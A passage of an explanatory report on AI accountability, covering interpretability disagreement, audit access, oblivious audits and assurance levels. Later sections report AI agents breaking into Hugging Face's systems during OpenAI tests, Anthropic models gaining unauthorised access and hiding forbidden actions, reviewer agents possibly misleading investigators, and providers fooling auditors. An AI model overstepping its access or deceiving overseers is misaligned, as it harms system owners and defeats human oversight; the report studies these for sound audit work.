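$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose ten analysts study the summariser. Four conclude that it drops freelance income because of the payment dates, three because of the payers' names, and three because of the amounts. Of the $10 \times 9 = 90$ ordered pairs of analysts, $4 \times 3 + 3 \times 2 + 3 \times 2 = 24$ agree, so the flip rate is $1 - 24/90$, or about 73.3 per cent. GPT-2 small's flip rate was almost the same, at 73.2 per cent.

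Mahale proposes a simpler criterion for deciding whether to file a claim. The most common claim must make up at least $1-\alpha$ of all the combinations, where $\alpha$ is the disagreement a regulator will tolerate. Mahale considered tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 per cent, which require shares of 95, 90 and 80 per cent. The ten analysts' most common claim has a share of 40 per cent, and GPT-2 small's has 41.1 per cent, so both fail at all three tolerances.

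Mahale also wrote claims for the person affected by a decision, stating which part of the input mattered most. Even the simplest version, with only two possible claims, had a flip rate of 39.5 per cent. Its most common claim had a share of 72.9 per cent, which was still too low for the claim to be filed.

An obvious remedy is to make all analysts use the same settings. The table shows how much disagreement remains if they all make one of the choices the same way.

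| Choice that everyone makes the same way | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| The score used to judge a circuit | 59.4% |
| The value given to a switched-off part | 70.1% |
| The method for ranking connections | 70.2% |
| How good a circuit must be | 70.7% |
| The altered text used for comparison | 70.9% |
| The wording of the test sentences | 72.3% |
| The random sample of sentences | 73.1% |

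A standard that fixed only one of these would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place.

### How much of the disagreement is real?

Some of this disagreement comes from circuit size alone. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, so one analyst may call the mechanism "sparse" and another "distributed" only because they stopped at different points. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the claim, the flip rate fell sharply to 27.1 per cent, still above the 20 per cent that Mahale had set in advance as the threshold for instability.

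The circuits from the analysis also carry information, since they were more consistent than circuits of the same size made from randomly chosen connections, which had a flip rate of 38.2 per cent when claims were about location only. Without the adjustment for size, the random circuits looked more consistent, but only because large random circuits touch every component of the model and always yield the same claim.

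The circuits do not appear to be different descriptions of one mechanism, since such descriptions should succeed and fail on the same sentences. Two circuits typically agreed on about 60 per cent of sentences, but almost all of that agreement would be expected by chance. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

The study's standard for a defensible analysis is easier to challenge. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits completed about 51 per cent of the sentences correctly, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. A careful analyst would probably reject them, even though published software allows the settings that produced them. But excluding them wouldn't solve the problem, because the flip rate was still between 43 and 57 per cent at each size from 200 to 2,000 connections.

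When circuits had 5,000 or more connections, every analysis gave the same claim, and so did every random circuit. A claim about a circuit of that size would satisfy the filing criterion perfectly but be uninformative. Agreement between analysts is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The company that files the claim could also manipulate the criterion, because it declares which settings are defensible and could list only settings that give the same claim.

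All of this concerns one small model and one task. Mahale doesn't predict whether the flip rate would be higher or lower in a large model. As of August 2026, a repeat on Pythia-160m, a model of similar size but different design, was planned but not yet run.

### Are neurons easier to read than researchers thought?

The connections in Mahale's study run between whole attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, 156 components in total. If analysts could interpret single neurons, they could make more specific claims than "early layers", and they wouldn't need a sparse autoencoder, whose design choices could also be disputed. Several studies in late 2026 suggest that interpreting single neurons is more feasible than most of the field had believed.

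In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known examples of superposition, such as the cat-and-car neuron, which responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles", and estimates that about 90 per cent of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and roughly another 7 per cent have two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, using older tools and an older model, found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things have grown from one job into neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

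Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says that the 90 per cent figure depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". The same kind of discretion produced Mahale's flip rate. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings.

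In the more rigorous follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, every time it processed text. Its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent, so its predictions seem to depend mostly on strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron's role. A second model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. That is an easy comparison, since random text is rarely related to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, simulating a neuron word by word from its description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching it off.

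In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These seemingly unrelated subjects are connected by the neuron's effect on the output, which is to make the word "John" more likely. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of the sampled cases or fewer.

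A model can be hard to read even if its individual neurons are readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. For Tigges and colleagues' model, the test gave a share of 12 per cent, higher than their own figure, because they had left out a group of neurons that is always active.

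Nobody could file descriptions of 286,000 neurons for every token of a bank statement, and a regulator could do little with them. A claim about the summariser would have to cover one behaviour, as Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons do. The analyst would still face most of Mahale's choices, such as how to switch neurons off and where to stop, but the parts would at least have meanings that can be described.

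### Where internal methods already help

Orgad and colleagues think researchers should judge an explanation by the decisions it makes possible. They call interpretability work actionable if its findings lead people to do something outside interpretability research that they would not otherwise have done. Their examples include finding mislabelled training data, predicting when a model will fail on unfamiliar inputs, and checking whether a clinical model relies too heavily on patients' demographic details. They also cite Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during a safety audit of one of its Claude models.

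They acknowledge that their examples are a small fraction of the literature. They also criticise researchers for comparing interpretability methods only with one another. In one benchmark of techniques for steering a language model's behaviour, changing the prompt or training the model further often worked better than interpretability methods.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. For a company that only needs a detector, the trained classifier is still the better choice.

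Their results on hidden properties are more relevant to a technical file. They compared the neurons of models before and after fine-tuning, including models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours, and this helped an auditor find those behaviours. They also examined models whose developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks, but most of the removal methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead. Such a model could easily pass an input-output test, because it gives wrong answers to the test questions, and a provider relying on that test would file a false statement in good faith.

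Claims like these are easier to check than a claim about where in the model a task happens. If an analysis of neurons suggests that a certain phrase triggers bad behaviour, anyone can type in the phrase and see whether it does. The regulator's evidence is then the behaviour, and the analysis was needed only to find it, so it hardly matters whether ten analysts would have drawn the same circuit.

The leading laboratories have moved towards specific questions like these. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, away from a long-term plan to understand models' mechanisms fully. The Anthropic team now also investigates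 incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, using the models' internal activity to look for the causes. A bank would want the same kind of investigation after a series of wrong refusals.

### Making findings reviewable

Ordinary peer review hasn't prevented contradictory findings. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their results couldn't be compared because their methods differed.

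Several interpretability methods give plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare this to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives.

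Lan and colleagues list checks that an outside reviewer could apply. The last column adapts some of them to the summariser.

| Weakness | Check | For the summariser |
|---|---|---|
| The method would explain anything | Run it on a random model | See whether it also "finds" an income circuit in an untrained copy |
| Favourable examples | Use random or complete data and report failures | Draw the statements at random from the bank's files |
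| Correlation taken for cause | Switch parts off or replace their activations | Test whether the missing income returns |
| The result depends on the comparison text | Use several kinds | Alter dates, payers and amounts separately |

Lan and colleagues propose developing such checks into guidelines on a shared platform, where researchers could post repeat experiments, negative results and criticism at any time. A separate record would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, so reviewers could see which conclusions no longer hold if an experiment fails. They cite as a precedent biologists' minimum list of what to report about certain genetic experiments. They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they don't want anyone to rely on an auditing system before it has been tried and refined.

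Mahale's protocol is narrower but ready to use. The analyst publishes the program that turns circuits into claims and a list of defensible settings, with a source for each setting. The program cannot be a language model, because variation in the model's output would mix with variation in the circuits. The analyst then reports the share of the most common claim, the flip rate and the number of analyses that produced nothing. A regulator who requires this protocol doesn't have to decide which settings are right, but should have someone other than the provider draw up the list of settings.

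### What would justify filing a circuit with a regulator?

Suppose the software company wants to claim in a filing that the summariser leaves out a payment when a certain group of neurons marks it as irregular. No regulator has set standards for such a claim. Mahale's criterion and the demands of Orgad et al. for causal tests, specific effects and fair comparisons suggest what those standards might be.

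| What the company should show | Test | Result that would justify filing |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts agree | An independent team runs 200 analyses, with settings drawn at random from a published list | Well over 80% give this claim, and random groups of neurons don't |
| The claim predicts new cases | Use the neurons to forecast omissions in 1,000 new statements | More accurate than a simple rule based on payment dates |
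| The neurons cause the omissions | Switch the group off | Most missing payments return and the rest of the summary stays the same |
| The claim fits the product | Repeat the tests on the version the bank uses | Same results, with a matching hash |

The first test can be smaller than Mahale's study, which helps because analyses of large models are expensive. If 172 of the 200 analyses gave the same claim, that claim's share would be 86 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 80 to 90 per cent. This result would barely meet the loosest of Mahale's three levels.

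The second test matters most for the file because it shows whether the circuit adds anything to input-output testing. If a rule about payment dates predicts the omissions just as well, the company should file the rule, which a loan officer can understand and use.

Arora and colleagues' grammar circuit is a step in this direction, since it passed causal tests in a model with 8 billion parameters. But the test sentences followed four simple templates, and choosing between "is" and "are" is far easier to isolate than deciding which of several hundred payments belong in a summary.

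Passing all four tests would support a claim about one mechanism, but not the claim that the summariser has no other mechanism that drops income. For that, the software company would still depend on broad testing and monitoring. The tests also require the model's weights. If the summariser runs only on the model company's servers, the software company can't run the tests and would have to file results it can't check.

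## What can an outside auditor establish, and with what access?

Regulators, journalists and consumer groups often have even less access to the summariser than the software company does, and can't see the summaries it writes. An audit is a structured check of a system or organisation against a stated criterion by someone other than its builders. What an audit can establish depends heavily on what the auditor can see.

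### Kinds of audit and levels of access

A system audit tests how a model or product behaves. An organisational audit examines how a company makes and enforces its decisions, including who can approve a release. An incident inquiry reconstructs how a single failure happened. The auditor may work for a regulator, have a contract with the company, or act uninvited, using the product as any customer would.

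| Access | What the auditor sees | With the credit tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | "Approve" or "refuse" for each set of statements |
| Grey-box | Some intermediate values as well | The summary, the exact risk score, the model's probability for each word |
| White-box | All internal values and the weights | The summariser's activations as it reads a statement |
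| Documents and people | Training data, logs, test reports, interviews | Whether the software company ever tested the tool on freelancers |

The last row is a separate kind of access, which an auditor can have with or without the model.

### A fairness check from outside

An auditor wants to know how much less often the tool approves freelancers than employees, to within 5 percentage points. If the auditor submits $n$ applications from each group and the approval rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the 95 per cent margin of error for the gap is

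$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With both rates near 50 per cent, each $p(1-p)$ is about 0.25. Setting the margin to 0.05 gives $n = 0.5 \times (1.96/0.05)^2$, or about 768 applications per group, which is the most this margin can require. With rates near 10 per cent, 277 per group would be enough. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would take four times as many applications.

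The tool could process 1,536 applications in a few hours, so the main difficulty is obtaining realistic ones. The result would also be ambiguous because freelancers might have lower incomes or more debt on average.

A paired test avoids this ambiguity. The auditor submits each set of statements twice with identical amounts, labelled as salary in one version and freelance fees in the other. If the tool refuses 10 per cent of applicants only in the freelance version and none only in the salary version, about 138 pairs are enough to estimate the effect to within 5 percentage points. The test needs only black-box access, and it would probably have exposed the fault that lost the applicant her loan.

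The same pattern of refusals could come from the summariser, the instruction to summarise "regular" income or the scoring model, so the pattern alone would not show who was at fault. To tell these causes apart, the auditor needs at least the summaries and the instruction.

### When does deeper access help?

Researchers disagree about how much access auditors need. Some call black-box access a necessary minimum, and others call it insufficient for any rigorous audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the value of all three resources on three tasks. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how far into the audited model the probe had access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large it was, using its size as a proxy for the auditor's computing power.

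In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. In the second, it had to detect when a developer cheated by answering a query with the model's real response to a different input. In the third, it had to identify whether a language model's reply was a lie. Scores for the last two tasks are the probability that the probe rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

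| Task | More data | Larger probe | Deeper access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a gap between groups | Error falls by 4 to 10 points with larger probes | Error falls by 2 to 10 points | Error falls by 1 to 3 points |
| Detecting swapped answers | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps | Score rises by about 0.19 in total |
| Detecting lies | Score rises by 0.17 without internal values, 0.06 with them | Score rises by at most 0.035 | Score rises by 0.13 with one internal layer, little after that |

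An auditor can measure a gap between groups from a model's outputs alone. Swapped answers are harder to detect this way because the developer picks them to look plausible. A probe that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing at detecting them, however many queries it had.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could trade one resource for another. A company that refuses to reveal its model's internal values might offer more queries instead. That exchange would be reasonable for a fairness audit, but useless for catching a company that swaps yes-or-no answers. For detecting lies, more queries would partly replace access to internal values. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internal values scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of a probe with 100 transcripts and one internal layer. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98.

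The lie detectors were much less reliable on types of lies they had not trained on. Their training examples all came from models instructed to deceive. With full access and the most data, the average score was 0.99 on that type of lie and 0.67 on other types. More data often worsened results on the other types, probably because the probe learned details specific to the training type. An auditor therefore could not justify certifying a model as honest on the basis of such a detector.

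The fairness results don't transfer directly to the bank either. The researchers trained the probe on 1,155 small models whose true gaps they knew, and nobody has that many credit tools with known gaps. A real auditor would use the simple formula above. The study is more useful as a guide to which kind of access is worth negotiating for.

### A language model as auditor

Writing hundreds of test cases and studying the answers is slow, so an auditor might give the work to an AI model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, using records from a large public trial, and then made 24 flawed copies, three of each model. Each copy had one planted flaw: it underestimated risk for a group of patients, reversed the effect of a risk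 factor, or made the predicted risk jump abruptly at an arbitrary value.

GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could get a model's predictions for any patient it invented, but it could not see the weights. In the 72 runs on models with a planted flaw, it found the flaw 69 times. A typical run took 16 minutes. The three runs on a model always agreed, so they are closer to one observation than three. Counted by model, it found 23 of 24 flaws, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 80 to 99 per cent. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals.

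A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24. It had an advantage, because they knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. But the instructions to GPT-6 Astra also named the three kinds, so the experiment doesn't show whether a language model would find a kind of flaw that nobody had thought of. That ability would be the main reason to prefer a language model to a script.

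GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of its reports, and 655 (60 per cent) failed. The program required an effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds, or about 6 percentage points for a patient whose risk is 50 per cent.

| Why the report failed | Number | Share of checkable reports |
|---|---|---|
| The effect was real but below the threshold | 412 | 38% |
| The effect appeared only for some patients | 79 | 7% |
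| The program did not find the effect | 164 | 15% |

Most failures were therefore exaggerations of real effects. Nearly all the effects below the threshold were small steps in models that are built out of steps. Exaggerations can still mislead a regulator. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the models without planted flaws, and on average it listed more problems for those models than for the flawed ones. A regulator therefore can't judge how bad a model is from the length of the list.

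The planted flaw was the first item on the list in 68 of the 69 runs that found it, so the order is informative when a serious flaw exists. When no flaw was planted, the first item passed the check in only 6 runs. Liu and Yang recommend having the language model propose problems and a program check each one with further queries before a person reads the list. This seems right and would take few resources.

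Giving GPT-6 Astra the weights of two of the models barely improved its description of them. Those models had 25 inputs, such as age and blood pressure, so queries could cover most of what they did. The credit tool's scoring model is similar, but queries can't cover most of what the summariser does because the number of possible bank statements is practically endless.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

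An auditor's queries are useful only if the answers come from the product that customers get. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. It then ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found, so the regulators saw fewer of them without Meta having to check its advertisements systematically.

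A company can also mislead an auditor by accident. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe "configuration drift", in which the model stays the same but the software around it changes. A new standing instruction, a looser filter or a different data source can make an audit's conclusions wrong within days.

An auditor has several ways to check that the tested system and the one in use are the same:

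- **Compare files.** The auditor hashes the model files it tested and compares the result with the hash of the files on the bank's server. Someone trustworthy has to take the second hash from the running system.
- **Compare answers.** The auditor sends the same applications through the audit channel and the ordinary customer channel. If two versions of the scoring model disagree on 1 per cent of applications, 300 random comparisons have a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one disagreement.
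- **Replay the log.** The auditor takes real applications from the bank's log, runs them through the tested system and compares the results with the logged ones. This works only if the log is honest and complete.

The scoring model's answers are simple to compare because it always gives the same score for the same input. A language model's wording can vary between runs, so the auditor has to compare how often each answer appears across many runs.

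To confirm that the credit tool it tested is the one the bank uses, an auditor has to compare the instruction, the settings and the software around the model, as well as the model's weights. The word "regular" was in the instruction and the bank set the cut-off, so a tool with identical weights could still treat freelancers differently. Someone has to repeat the comparison whenever any of these parts changes.

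### Hiding the questions

A company that can recognise an auditor's queries needs to falsify very few answers. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculated how few. If the true gap between two groups is $d$, the permitted gap is $\varepsilon$, and the smaller group has $n_{\min}$ cases in the audit, the company must change at least

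$$(d-\varepsilon)\, n_{\min}$$

answers. Take the earlier audit, with 768 freelancers and 768 employees, and imagine that the true gap is 15 points and the limit is 10. The company can pass by changing 39 of its 1,536 answers.

The usual defence is to include some "canaries", cases whose real answers the auditor already knows, for example from customers who have shared their results. If the company changes $m$ of $n$ answers at random and can't recognise the $k$ canaries, the chance of catching it is about

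$$1-\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^{k}$$

With 39 changed answers and 20 canaries, the chance is 40 per cent.

Godinot and colleagues improve the auditor's odds by ensuring that the company never learns which cases the auditor uses. The auditor and the company first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The company runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers, using a code that would expose any later change. The auditor then picks a smaller set and fetches those answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up database entries without revealing which ones. The auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit.

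They applied their formulas to a model trained on real credit card data, assuming a company that wanted to hide half of the gap between men and women. The company would have to change 38 of 6,750 answers in an ordinary audit and 152 of 13,500 in the hidden audit. With 50 canaries, the chance of catching it rose from 20 per cent in the ordinary audit to 36 per cent in the hidden one. In a data set of hateful posts where one group was very small, the chance rose only from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent.

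Cheating is easier to detect when a company changes a larger share of its answers. Hiding the same gap takes the same share in a larger set of cases, so the size of the set doesn't itself make detection easier. The share doubles in the credit example because a company that doesn't know which cases count has to over-correct to be reasonably sure of passing. A company willing to accept an even chance of failing could change the same share as before and would be no easier to catch. Hiding the questions therefore works mainly against companies that badly want to avoid failing, which is probably most of them.

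Once the two sides have set up the system, each lookup takes between 1 millisecond and 3.6 seconds, depending on the size of the database. The smallest database tested could hold yes-or-no answers to 13,500 applications, so fetching 6,750 of them would take about 7 seconds. The company doesn't have to change its model.

### Proving the computation

Even with hidden questions, an auditor can't be sure that the answers came from the company's real model. The company can in principle prove this with cryptography. It first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the committed model produced the answer but reveals nothing else about the model. If the bank's customers also received proofs tied to the same commitment, the auditor would know that the model that answered the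 hidden questions also made the customers' decisions.

The drawback is the amount of computation. Godinot and colleagues say that such proofs may add significant overhead, though they give no figure, and may need the company's active cooperation. A related method, encrypted inference, runs the model on a question that the company can't read. It needs at least one encrypted matrix multiplication for every layer of the network, compared with one per question for a private lookup, and often requires changes to the model itself. Either method might suit a small scoring model, but neither is likely to be practical soon for a bank's language model that reads hundreds of pages of statements a minute.

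Secure hardware could let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights, and without the company seeing the tests. The tests would run in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that can produce a signed record of which program it is running. Both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this on Nvidia chips, but as of January 2026 only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

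These methods show that a particular model gave a particular answer. None of them can prove that a model is fair or safe, and the auditor still has to ask the right questions.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much deception and error the auditor could have missed. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of companies that develop the most advanced models. The costs they give are their own rough estimates.

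| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; \$300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, word probabilities, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; \$1 million or more | Grey-box access, safety documents, incident records, interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
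| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, undisclosed large training runs | Collusion, compromised monitoring equipment |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs and hardware checks throughout, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception by a well-funded company | Entirely new methods of evasion |

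In January 2026 they thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 would become so by mid-2026. They considered the upper two levels out of reach until 2027 at the earliest.

At the lowest level, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust, so a dishonest company could mislead an auditor who truthfully reports, "We found no evidence of danger in three weeks." The main benefit of the scale is that auditors must disclose this reliance. Nobody has tested whether audits at a higher level catch more problems in practice. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments.

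The scheme is too expensive for most products. A level 1 audit costs roughly a hundred times what the European Commission expected companies to pay to verify a high-risk system. The model company could afford an audit and share the result with all its customers, but the software company couldn't rely on that result alone because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, safe components can make an unsafe product. The summariser might pass every test its maker runs and still leave out freelance income when someone else instructs it to look for "regular" payments.

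They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit of only its best-behaved product can mislead. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, made an early attempt at this wider view in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

### What METR could learn about Anthropic

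Anthropic publishes reports in which it argues, claim by claim, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a long section on misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's opinion of that section.

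The reviewers had access only to the internal version of the report. They ran no tests on the models, so their review, which they call "relatively lightweight", falls short of even the lowest assurance level. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and to a lesser extent because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have formed too favourable a view, with no way of knowing it.

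In November, METR published a much deeper assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using extensive internal data that Anthropic had shared. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself.

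The public can check much less of this work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

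The lighter review was published in full, but the published version of the deeper one left out most of its best evidence. This is probably common, because the evidence an auditor most needs is often what a company most wants to keep from its rivals. Outsiders then have to trust the auditor instead of the company. That is an improvement, since METR has less to gain from a favourable finding, but a second auditor with the same access would be a better safeguard than a longer public report.

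Preparing material for an outside auditor can reveal incidents that a developer's own search missed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records of model activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling material for METR noticed records the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

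### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They describe their work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

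They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What reasoning did they write down?
5. Did they try to hide their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself encourage the behaviour?

The first six questions resembled ones METR had proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement excluded everything else, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned remedies were adequate.

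The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' activity, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request each set of data.

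The original plan gave the investigators two days and about 285 records, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 records chosen by a broader rule. To check for gaps, they drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had the records of the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. This is the same technique as comparing a log with a second record, and it gave them a reason besides OpenAI's word to trust the data.

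Even so, the three investigators couldn't read 1,300 very long records in six days. They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis. Those agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Some of the agents that joined the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators say they can't rule out that the model misled them. An auditor with more time, or with another company's model to repeat part of the analysis, could have reduced that risk.

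METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly \$400,000. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts marked in the text. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their findings. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

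No law required OpenAI to admit them. Goyal and colleagues note that California's SB 53 didn't even require a report of the breach, because the breach fell outside the law's narrow definition of a critical incident.

The inquiry gives a detailed and fairly well-supported account of what the agents did. That helps establish causal responsibility, but none of the seven questions was about whether anyone at OpenAI had neglected a duty. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's account beforehand, and checking it was outside their remit.

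## What makes human control of a deployed system effective?

When a bank's system is about to wrongly refuse an applicant, only the bank's own staff can prevent the mistake, because an audit may not take place until months later. The AI Act's human control obligations rely on such staff, but they can only intervene if the software lets them and their employer gives them the time and authority.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

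Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the software company must supply the credit tool in a form that lets the bank's overseers understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the tool so that it halts "in a safe state". The design must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The company can build safeguards into the tool or specify them for the bank to carry out.

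The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the bank to give its overseers "the necessary support" as well as competence, training and authority. If the bank has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when officers follow the instructions, it must tell the software company and the authorities, and suspend use.

Neither the bank nor the software company can make oversight work alone. An override button is useless if the bank's managers punish officers for pressing it, and the software company can't stop them. The bank can give its officers an hour per file, but it can't add a button to someone else's software or warn officers about a weakness it doesn't know about.

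Some scholars think Article 14 binds only developers, and the wording alone seems to support them, since the article is about how the provider designs and supplies the system. Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, argues for reading the two articles together, because control features are pointless if nobody has the job of using them. If the software company's chosen safeguard is that officers compare each summary with the statements, only the bank can make that happen. Constantino also thinks a deployer could plausibly disclaim responsibility for oversight if the system gave it no means to oversee. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), similarly has the provider supply the measures and the deployer implement them.

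Australia's Robodebt system shows what can happen when nobody checks an automated system's results. From 2016, it compared welfare recipients' records with their tax data and generated debts for supposed overpayments, often wrongly. People had to prove that they didn't owe the money. A federal court ruled the system unlawful in 2019. According to Constantino, the government had relied on the system without having anyone check its accuracy.

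### Meaningful human control

A person's presence doesn't guarantee control. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", mainly with autonomous weapons in mind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises them:

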